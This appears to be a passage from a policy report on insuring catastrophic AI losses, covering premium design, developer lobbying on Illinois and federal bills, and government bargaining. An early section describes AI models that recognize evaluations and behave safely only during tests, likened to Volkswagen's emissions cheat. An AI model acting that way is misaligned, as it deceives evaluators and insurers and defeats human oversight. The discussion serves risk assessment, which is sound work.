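The credibility formula assumes that a customer's risk stays the same, which is a poor assumption for an AI developer. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. A developer's record therefore partly reflects older models it no longer sells.

If each year's evidence is worth half as much as the next year's, even an endless record is worth only two years of fresh evidence. *Z* could then never exceed 0.4% for catastrophes, with *k* at 495, but could still reach 67% for near misses, with *k* at 1. With change this rapid, an insurer can't wait for a history of disasters, but frequent evidence keeps much of its value if the insurer keeps collecting it. Trout and colleagues propose repeating tests about every quarter. The 2024 proposal to charge for each training run also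 helps, because every new model would get a new fee.

A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut the pollution only then. An AI model could do something similar without anyone planning it. Suppose one model behaves dangerously 5% of the time but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those, while another behaves dangerously 2% of the time and recognizes 20% of tests. The first would behave dangerously in 1% of tests and the second in 1.6%, so an insurer relying on the tests would charge more for the second model, even though it is safer.

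A model is less likely to recognize that it is being evaluated when the evidence comes from real use. Insurers of ordinary businesses could get this evidence from the model's provider, which can see how often it blocks requests and what its customers' agents do. In a pool of developers, the provider is the insured, so outside auditors would have to collect or check the records.

### When developers work for the score

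Charging by test scores can be worse than charging everyone the same if developers neglect dangers the tests miss. Suppose a developer has enough engineers for $10 million of safety work a year. Each dollar spent on dangers the tests cover prevents $1 of expected losses, and each dollar spent on other dangers prevents $4. Under a flat premium, the developer divides the work evenly and prevents $25 million of expected losses. If test-based premiums lead it to spend the whole $10 million on dangers the tests cover, it prevents only $10 million.

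Now suppose that each dollar spent on the tested dangers also cuts the premium by $2. The developer then has a reason to move all its engineers to those dangers, which would prevent only $10 million in losses. If it could easily hire more engineers, it could do the extra work on the tested dangers without neglecting the others, but qualified engineers are scarce.

This is a better argument for flat prices than the claim that nobody can rank developers. Its strength depends on how much the tests miss and how large the discount is. At a discount of 10 cents per dollar, the developer would have much less reason to move its engineers. The insurer can also change the tests without notice and add tests for new dangers as researchers find them.

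Part of the premium should probably stay equal in any case, at least per unit of computing power, because the worst accident may be one that nobody has thought to test for. Before September 2001, American insurers rated buildings in detail for fire risk, but those ratings would not have shown which buildings terrorists would attack.

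## Which AI developers would want risk-based premiums

Even if a government could rate AI developers well enough to charge them different prices, the developers would lobby over whether it should. In the previous section's example, four developers each pay $100 million a year under a flat premium. Under risk-based premiums, they pay $50 million, $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, so the two safest save $50 million each and the riskiest pays $100 million more. The total is the same either way, so an industry association that represents all four has little reason to support the change.

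### When a developer doesn't know its rating

A developer with no idea where it would rank would see each of the four premiums as equally likely. They average $100 million, the same as the flat premium, so any cost of being rated would make it prefer the flat premium.

A more confident developer might expect to pay either $50 million or $200 million. The table compares its yearly result with the flat premium and shows how likely a safe rating must be for the developer to prefer risk-based pricing. The costs other than the premium are invented.

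| What the developer counts | Result if rated safe | Result if rated dangerous | Chance of a safe rating needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium only | +$50 million | −$100 million | 67% |
| Premium, plus $10 million for inspections and delay | +$40 million | −$110 million | 73% |
| The same, with public ratings that win a safe developer $20 million of business and cost a dangerous one $80 million | +$60 million | −$190 million | 76% |

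A developer that thinks it has a 70% chance of a safe rating would want risk-based premiums if the rating were free and secret, but not once it took the inspections into account.

Delaying a release to rate the model could matter more to a developer than the premium. If a new model earns $300 million a month, a two-week delay costs about $140 million. Even a developer certain of a safe rating would prefer the flat price, because the rating would save it only $50 million in premiums. But a developer whose models must pass tests anyway bears these costs under either price, so laws that require tests and audits remove much of a safe developer's reason to oppose risk-based premiums.

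Developers would also disagree about whether to base premiums on safety practices or model capabilities. Anthropic, which has well-graded safety practices and a model unusually capable of hacking, would gain from a premium based on practices, while a careless company with weak models would gain from one based on capabilities. Both could say they supported risk-based pricing and still fight over the formula, as large and small banks have.

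### Raising a rival's costs

A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more, because the competitors then charge more or sell less. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this effect in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a premium based on usage costs a safe developer $1 per customer a year and its rival $4, and the market price rises by $2. The safe developer earns $1 more per customer, or $50 million a year if it has 50 million customers.

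A fixed yearly premium would not have this effect unless it drove the rival out of business. The rival would owe the same amount however many customers it served, so it would have no reason to raise its prices. A premium is unlikely to drive out the largest developers. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion, which is 200 times the gap between the lowest and highest premiums in the example. Prices would also stay the same if customers could switch to models from developers outside the pool, such as foreign ones. The safe developer would then just pay $1 more per customer.

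An equal charge can raise rivals' costs too if the rivals are small. A flat $100 million is 20% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.5% for one that takes in $20 billion. A large developer that wanted to keep newcomers out would therefore want no exemption for small companies.

The largest developers have asked for rules that exempt small ones. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested limiting new duties to developers with about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. In 2026 the company raised the revenue figure to $500 million. Exempting start-ups is also an easy way to reduce opposition to a law, but asking for these exemptions does not fit the theory that large developers want rules in order to burden small ones.

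They could still gain an advantage over other large companies. Anthropic noted in the same 2025 post that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had policies like the one it wanted the law to require. Complying would cost those companies little, but a large competitor without a policy would have to spend more.

Companies that gain from a rule often have allies who want it for moral reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers sold more when the stores were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers did not have to argue for it in public. Groups that campaign on AI safety could help a developer that wants risk-based premiums in the same way, whatever the developer's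 motive.

Still, even a safe developer may prefer a safety rule to a premium. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained a similar preference among polluters in "Polluters' Profits and Political Response" (1975). A company that meets a limit on pollution pays nothing for the pollution that remains, while a tax charges it for every ton. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on tests and audits, which leave it with an expected loss of $50 million. A rule requiring the tests and audits costs it $20 million, and adding a risk-based premium equal to the expected loss raises the total to $70 million. Developers can therefore sincerely support strict safety rules and still not want to pay for the risk that remains.

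### The liability shield in Illinois

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly whether it would want premiums based on risk. The closest evidence is what developers have said about liability and safety duties, including the positions OpenAI and Anthropic took on two Illinois bills.

SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from lawsuits over accidents in which a model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage (PPC Land, 2026). The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person. The protection applied if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan and a report on the model.

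This shield amounts to free catastrophe insurance, with victims bearing the losses. Every developer that met the conditions would have paid the same zero premium, whatever its risk. The shield also covered only the most severe damage, so a developer could have owed money for $900 million of property damage and nothing for $1.1 billion.

OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most prominent developers to take a position, although the shield would probably also have covered Google, Meta and xAI.

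Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report dangerous incidents, and would have made them liable if a model caused a child serious harm.

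In May, OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in the bill. According to Transformer, which obtained the testimony, she explained that OpenAI had said nothing about that provision and that some people took its silence as an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

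By then, OpenAI also lost little by giving up the shield. In April, Cunningham had written that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed SB 315, a new version of SB 3261. It follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and adds annual independent audits. Transformer notes that New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act because of industry opposition. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

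Supporting audits was a larger change for OpenAI than dropping the shield. The company had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that included third-party audits, according to Tech Policy Press. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's chief of global affairs asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law.

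### What the two companies asked of Congress

In June 2026 both companies published plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed yearly audits, incident reports and a test of the most capable models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the test. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

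OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which leaves room for narrower protection. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, says the blueprint states only a general principle, even though liability is what would make the other duties matter.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days later, was more specific. It said that complying with a federal law should not by itself give immunity from claims under state law. Congress should override state law only after passing rules at least as strict as the strongest in the framework, and only on the subjects those rules cover. The framework also set out ways for the government to fine developers or stop them from releasing dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that the law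 should treat advanced models like airplanes, which need to pass technical tests.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes its terms. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could stop a model.

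The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Those are the main subjects of SB 315, which Anthropic had endorsed five months earlier. The draft includes federal versions of the same duties, so it would break with the June framework only if they are less strict than the state rules.

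### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have said less about these bills. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signed agreements to let CAISI test their models before release, though the announcement later disappeared from the agency's website. Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

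Self-interest alone does not easily explain Musk's support for the bill, because xAI has since received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and would probably pay more if premiums were based on safety practices. His support may show only that backing a bill costs less than running a careful company. None of these positions shows whether a company would accept a higher premium than its competitors.

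### Duties that grow with size or with risk

The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic backed differ in how much a developer's duties depend on its danger.

| Proposal | Support | Who is covered | What changes with measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | OpenAI, which later rejected the shield | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or over $100 million of computing | Nothing |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for the audits and frameworks | No main duty |
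| OpenAI's blueprint | OpenAI | Large frontier developers | Only the most capable models need a federal test |
| Anthropic's framework | Anthropic | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | The government may fine developers for models that pose a significant risk, or ban them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Frontier developers | A judge may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

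Both companies support uniform duties for developers above a size threshold. OpenAI has also pressed for the same duties in every state. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned that adding to the core requirements that state laws share would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork that is costly to follow.

Size is a rough measure of danger, and the one companies already report to investors. Above the threshold, most duties are the same until a model is dangerous enough for the government to stop it. Suppose two covered models, neither dangerous enough to stop, have expected losses of $10 million and $100 million a year. Both developers would owe the same tests, audits and reports, but under risk-based premiums the second would pay ten times as much as the first.

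OpenAI and Anthropic have both made statements that a supporter of risk-based premiums could quote. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and said obligations should be "proportionate to capabilities and risks". Anthropic wrote that no developer should gain or lose on grounds unrelated to its model's capabilities or evaluation record. That principle would allow a surcharge for a bad record, but Anthropic was writing about fines and bans.

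Neither company listed insurance among developers' obligations, but the evidence they want developers to produce would make risk-based pricing easier. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would say publicly whether it agreed. Audits under SB 315 would add to this evidence, since the law sets requirements for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

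The calls for insurance have come from outside the companies. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be a "decent step" because insurers would then try to work out the risks. According to PPC Land, Gabriel Weil, who proposed the catastrophe bonds described in the previous section, warned that a government backstop without the strict regulation that reactors face would mean giving up on reducing the risk.

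### Principle or advantage

Anthropic's conduct may be sincere. It opposed immunity for developers in April, when a rival supported it, and again in its own proposal in June, although immunity would have protected Anthropic too. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was now backing some bills it had not endorsed before, after reconsidering them in light of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Self-interest would also explain most of the same facts. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so rules that publicize safety practices help it advertise its strengths. OpenAI gave up the shield after its chances had faded, and endorsed audits that would not start until 2028. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes or might simply be "reading the room".

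Support for SB 315 can't settle the question, because safety groups and the companies both wanted the bill, like the Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's account. Cases where they disagree, such as Anthropic's October draft bill, are more informative. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft put business interests ahead of safety and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to restrain everyone.

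Bullock read the draft more charitably. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, mainly because it gave the government less power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency. A developer might sincerely want to limit those powers if it expected a hostile president to abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June.

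But fear of the White House does not explain why the draft would override state audit rules, which give the president no power. A more likely reason is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, or that Anthropic thought a Republican Congress would not pass a bill without preemption. On October 20 the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A revision that drops the override of state audits but keeps the limits on emergency shutdowns would fit Bullock's explanation, while the reverse would better fit the critics'.

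A proposal for risk-based premiums would be a better test than any of these bills because each company would have money at stake in the position it took. A developer that backed such premiums while thinking it had less than a two-thirds chance of a safe rating, as in the first row of the example, would not be doing so to save money. Continuing to back them after a bad rating would be even stronger evidence that saving money wasn't its motive. A company is probably looking for a discount if it wants the government to rate practices when its own practices look best, and capabilities when its models fall behind.

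The government could learn more by asking every developer to comment on a premium formula before it issues the first ratings. At that stage each company knows less about how it will be rated, so it has to argue about whether the formula measures danger well. Once the ratings are out, each can calculate how much any change to the formula would raise or lower its premium.

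## Bargaining between governments and a few AI developers

FEMA has about 4.5 million flood policies, so it can announce a rate and lose very little if one owner refuses to pay. A public backstop for catastrophic AI losses might have only five large American customers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If one of them refused the price, the pool would lose a fifth of its members, and the government might lose a model it relies on. Each developer could therefore ask for its own terms, and its premium would depend partly on how badly each side needed a deal.

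### How each side's alternatives set the price

John Nash gave the standard model of two-sided negotiation in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Under Nash's assumptions, two sides that can pay each other split their combined gain over their fallbacks equally.

Suppose a developer would pay at most *V* a year for the government's cover, which adds *C* a year to the government's expected costs. Without a deal, the government would also lose *B* a year, for example because the developer stopped supplying the military. The total gain from a deal is *V* − *C* + *B*, and an equal split gives the premium

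*P* = (*V* + *C* − *B*) ÷ 2

The amounts in the table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | *V* | *C* | *B* | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government can easily replace the developer | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| The government can't replace the developer | 300 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Easily replaced, but the government would pay half of any loss anyway | 150 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
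| Easily replaced, but the government would pay all of any loss anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irreplaceable developer pays a premium equal to half of its $100 million expected loss. In general, the premium falls below the expected loss when *B* exceeds *V* − *C*, which is $200 million here.

Negotiated prices could even favor the most dangerous developer, because the company with the most capable model is probably both the hardest to replace and the one that could do the most damage. If its *V* is $400 million, its *C* is $200 million and its *B* is $300 million, it pays $150 million, or 75 cents per dollar of expected loss. A smaller rival with a *V* of $150 million, a *C* of $50 million and a *B* of zero pays $100 million, or $2 per dollar of expected loss.

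This assumes the developer would walk away, which is doubtful. A company with billions in revenue would probably not stop selling to the military over a $200 million premium. It would keep selling without the cover, so *B* would be close to zero. Compulsory cover makes the threat more serious, because the government would have to shut down a developer that refused to pay. But the developer would then lose its whole business, so *V* would rise too, and the price could move in either direction.

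A government can resist developers' requests for discounts by putting one premium formula for all of them into law. If five developers pay the same premium, a $100 million discount for one would have to go to all of them and would cost the government $500 million, so it has a strong reason to refuse. The simplest such formula is a flat premium. A fixed rate per dollar of expected loss also works, but each developer could still negotiate over its risk rating.

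### Leverage on both sides in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much a government can come to need one company. Trout and colleagues report that the head of the National Security Agency told senators that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during a demonstration. Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A government that wants its banks and agencies to use the model to fix their own systems needs the developer's cooperation.

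Private companies depend on the developers as well. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so shutting one down would interrupt work at thousands of firms. They also estimate that the top AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, which gives politicians another reason to avoid a confrontation.

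But the government can also threaten developers, as it did with Anthropic in 2026 through the Pentagon ban and short-lived export controls on the company's most advanced models. Because the controls ended quickly, it is hard to tell which side had more bargaining power.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its models, and the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. The task force did not specify the consequences, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

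The government can also improve its alternatives to a deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that he wanted more open-source American models, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. If agencies could switch to an open model, they would lose less by refusing a developer's terms.

A threat to block releases also matters less to a company that has already slowed down. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI.

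### Expecting a rescue

A developer may not need to bargain for a backstop if it expects the government to pay anyway. Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Trout argues in his 2025 article that charity hazard requires a disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry important enough that the government would prop it up. He thinks AI clearly meets the first condition and increasingly meets the second.

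A rescue need not save the company. The government might contain the damage, pay the victims, or help the developer recover with cheap loans and contracts. Trout looks briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and finds that the responsible companies got little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services and money. He also notes that an accident could provoke harsh regulation instead of a bailout, as Three Mile Island did. A developer that fears such regulation has less reason to count on a rescue.

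Trout and colleagues conclude that governments should openly promise to pay, because they can't credibly deny in advance that they would. An open promise would let the government ask for something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or premiums, but it gives developers no reason to agree. The developer in the last row of the table already expects full protection and will pay nothing more for it. The government could collect a premium from that developer only by making it compulsory before an accident made the developer's collapse a national problem.

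### Splitting a $50 billion loss five ways

Suppose one developer's model causes $50 billion of damage. Trout and colleagues consider losses above that amount almost uninsurable in ordinary private markets. If the five developers split the $50 billion equally, as reactor owners would, each owes $10 billion.

Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so its share would cost about five weeks of profit. Meta, which made about $62 billion, would need about two months. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says that Anthropic's share offering reportedly drew orders for six times more shares than it had to sell, so in a normal year it could probably raise $10 billion. After an AI disaster, investors would be much less willing to provide money, and the developers that needed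 it would all need it at once.

If the company that caused the accident went bankrupt without paying anything, the other four would owe $12.5 billion each. If a second one failed, the remaining three would owe $16.7 billion each.

The government could let each developer pay its share over ten years, at $1 billion a year. It would then have to compensate the victims first and collect from the developers later. As a creditor of all five companies, it would have a financial reason to keep them in business, which would make its threats to stop dangerous models less credible.

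Rival developers would also fight over equal shares much harder than reactor owners did. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion accident, and the five developers' risks are in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.

| Developer's relative risk | Share of a $50 billion loss, by risk | Average yearly cost, by risk | Average yearly cost, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two developers) | $5 billion each | $50 million | $100 million |
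| 2 (two developers) | $10 billion each | $100 million | $100 million |
| 4 (one developer) | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

Each of the two safest developers would overpay by $50 million a year under equal shares. The equivalent overpayment for a reactor owner was about $40,000. A safe developer might still accept equal shares if the alternative were no backstop, but it would have a strong reason to ask for a better formula first.

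The pool would also make each developer pay for an accident at a competitor. The others might recover some of the cost by winning the failed company's customers. But they could also lose customers if the public turned against AI in general. Trout considers this likely enough that he compares the companies to reactor owners after Three Mile Island. If he is right, developers have a reason to inspect one another, and there are few enough of them to agree on how.

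### What developers can buy today

In its offering documents, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to a passage quoted in the National Law Review. It added that it might be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe.

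Anthropic's IPO filing also discloses costs the company already has. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing lists uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

The heavy demand for the shares suggests that the warning did not frighten investors. They may think a catastrophe is unlikely, but they also have little reason to care how large it would be, because they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Any loss beyond the company's assets would fall on the victims or the government.

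Insurers offer very little by comparison. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which would pay 3% of a $10 billion share. After talking with insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout would require $2 billion of cover, but he expects the market to fail well before that amount.

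The people who sell the insurance agree there isn't enough. George Lewin-Smith, head of the specialist insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies could afford billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of the broker Marsh said there was too little capacity for every part of the risk but that this was changing. Both have an interest in attracting money to the market, though Lewin-Smith was also admitting that he couldn't supply what his best customers wanted.

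Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop, the Journal reports, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare one. The administration is relying on liability instead. Bessent and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

### What Bessent refused

At the September hearing, Bessent said the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for." He argued that safety was best served if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

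That only loosely described what the companies had asked for. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the industry slow down and wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This looks like a request for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and it would not have protected anyone from paying for a disaster. Bessent may have been thinking of that waiver, but his argument about creators paying for what they build does not apply to it.

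OpenAI had come closer to asking for an exemption when it testified for the Illinois liability shield, but it disowned the shield in May. Neither company asked for a general exemption in its June plan for a federal law.

Bessent's refusal of immunity still matters in a negotiation over a backstop, because a developer that must pay for its accidents has more reason to buy cover. But its effect is limited. A company with $15 billion that faces a $50 billion claim can't pay the remaining $35 billion. Courts have also not settled whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. If a developer thinks it would win half of such cases, insurance against losing them is worth roughly half as much to it as it would be if it expected to lose them all.

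A government that refuses to grant AI developers immunity could still give them a free backstop. The backstop would relieve a developer of large losses almost as well as the Illinois shield, but the government would compensate the victims.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None requires a company to buy insurance or pay into a pool. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

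Sacks suggested an indirect connection. Companies buy directors-and-officers insurance to protect their executives from personal liability. Sacks wrote that if the internal controls produced a report of a safety problem, an insurer could in some circumstances use it to deny that coverage. An executive who ignored the report might then have to pay a judgment personally.

Denying directors-and-officers cover could make executives fix the problems they learn about. It could also make them prefer that nobody write those problems down. The same difficulty arises when an insurer charges for near misses. And because this cover protects executives, denying it would not compensate the people a model had harmed.

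### How three proposed designs would set prices

Several researchers have proposed ways to divide catastrophic AI losses among insurers, developers and the government. Their plans differ most in who would decide what each developer pays.

| Proposal | Who pays for losses | Who decides the price | What a safer developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Private insurers, an industry pool, then federal reinsurance | Private insurers, for their own layer | Access to the cover, if it meets the conditions |
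| Trout (2025) | One specialized insurer, ideally a mutual | The insurer, which its members own if it is a mutual | A lower price, if the insurer can measure safety |
| Trout and colleagues | A mutual, bond investors, the rest of the industry, then the government | Each layer separately | A lower price where insurers use test results |

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025), a law article, would require developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the government would reinsure the extreme ones. The summary of the plan includes eligibility criteria that the government could adapt, but no price for the federal layer. Eligibility rules encourage a developer to meet the minimum but not to exceed it. With five customers, the government would also find it hard to carry out a threat to exclude one, because that would leave the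 public without compensation for harm caused by the company it trusts least.

Stetler draws on federal programs for reactors, terrorism, floods and crops. These programs made cover available, but reactor owners owe equal charges, insurers get terrorism reinsurance free, and flood premiums fell far short of the risk for decades. A program that copied their structure without a pricing rule would probably end up with similar pricing.

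Trout's 2025 proposal would require each of the few frontier AI companies to have about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes from a highly rated insurer. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the largest developers would otherwise be insuring themselves with their own money.

No insurer sells that much cover, so Trout would give the developers two options. They could form a mutual, which would return its surpluses to its members. If they could not agree on one, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly, at substantially higher prices. In Nash's terms, the threat of joint cover worsens the developers' fallback, which gives them a reason to agree on a mutual. The threat works only if the government would really force insurers to sell. Otherwise, the law would halt AI development for lack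 of insurance, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory.

In a mutual insurer, the developers bargain with each other instead of with the government. The members elect the board, so if there are five with equal votes, any three can choose a pricing formula that favors them. Three developers with weaker models could vote to base premiums on capability, or three with good safety grades could vote to base them on safety practices. Trout's requirement of a high financial rating would stop the members from charging too little in total, but would not stop a majority from overcharging the other two.

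Cash-funded cover is also limited in size. Five developers could fund $2 billion of cover by paying in $400 million each, but that would pay only 4% of a $50 billion loss. For losses above $2 billion, the government would again be making an unpriced promise unless it sold another layer of cover.

The catastrophe chapter of Trout and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does add more layers, including a mutual alongside catastrophe bonds. The bonds may not add much, since they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. If a developer went bankrupt, the rest of the industry would owe whatever that developer could not pay. In the $50 billion example, if one developer ran out of money after paying $20 billion and the other four split the rest equally, each would owe $7.5 billion. That is less than the $10 billion each would owe if all five shared the whole loss equally,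 and the company that caused the loss would pay first.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could charge premiums for the top layer and spend them on managing disruption caused by AI. They do not say how the premiums should vary between developers, and they leave a full treatment to a later paper. They want the government to share classified test scores, which would also give it something valuable to offer in the negotiation, since no private tester could produce them.

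All three designs need an estimate of how large the losses could be. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the terrorism program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate their own losses and the government's. The 2026 scenario combined a plane crash on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

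A government could use the same exercise for AI to learn whether to prepare for a loss of $50 billion or $500 billion before it agreed to a price. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters may be larger and harder to imagine than terrorist attacks, and that one could set off others. The exercise also measures only the size of a loss, not its probability or which developer is most likely to cause it. For those estimates, the government would depend heavily on information from the five companies whose premiums it was negotiating.
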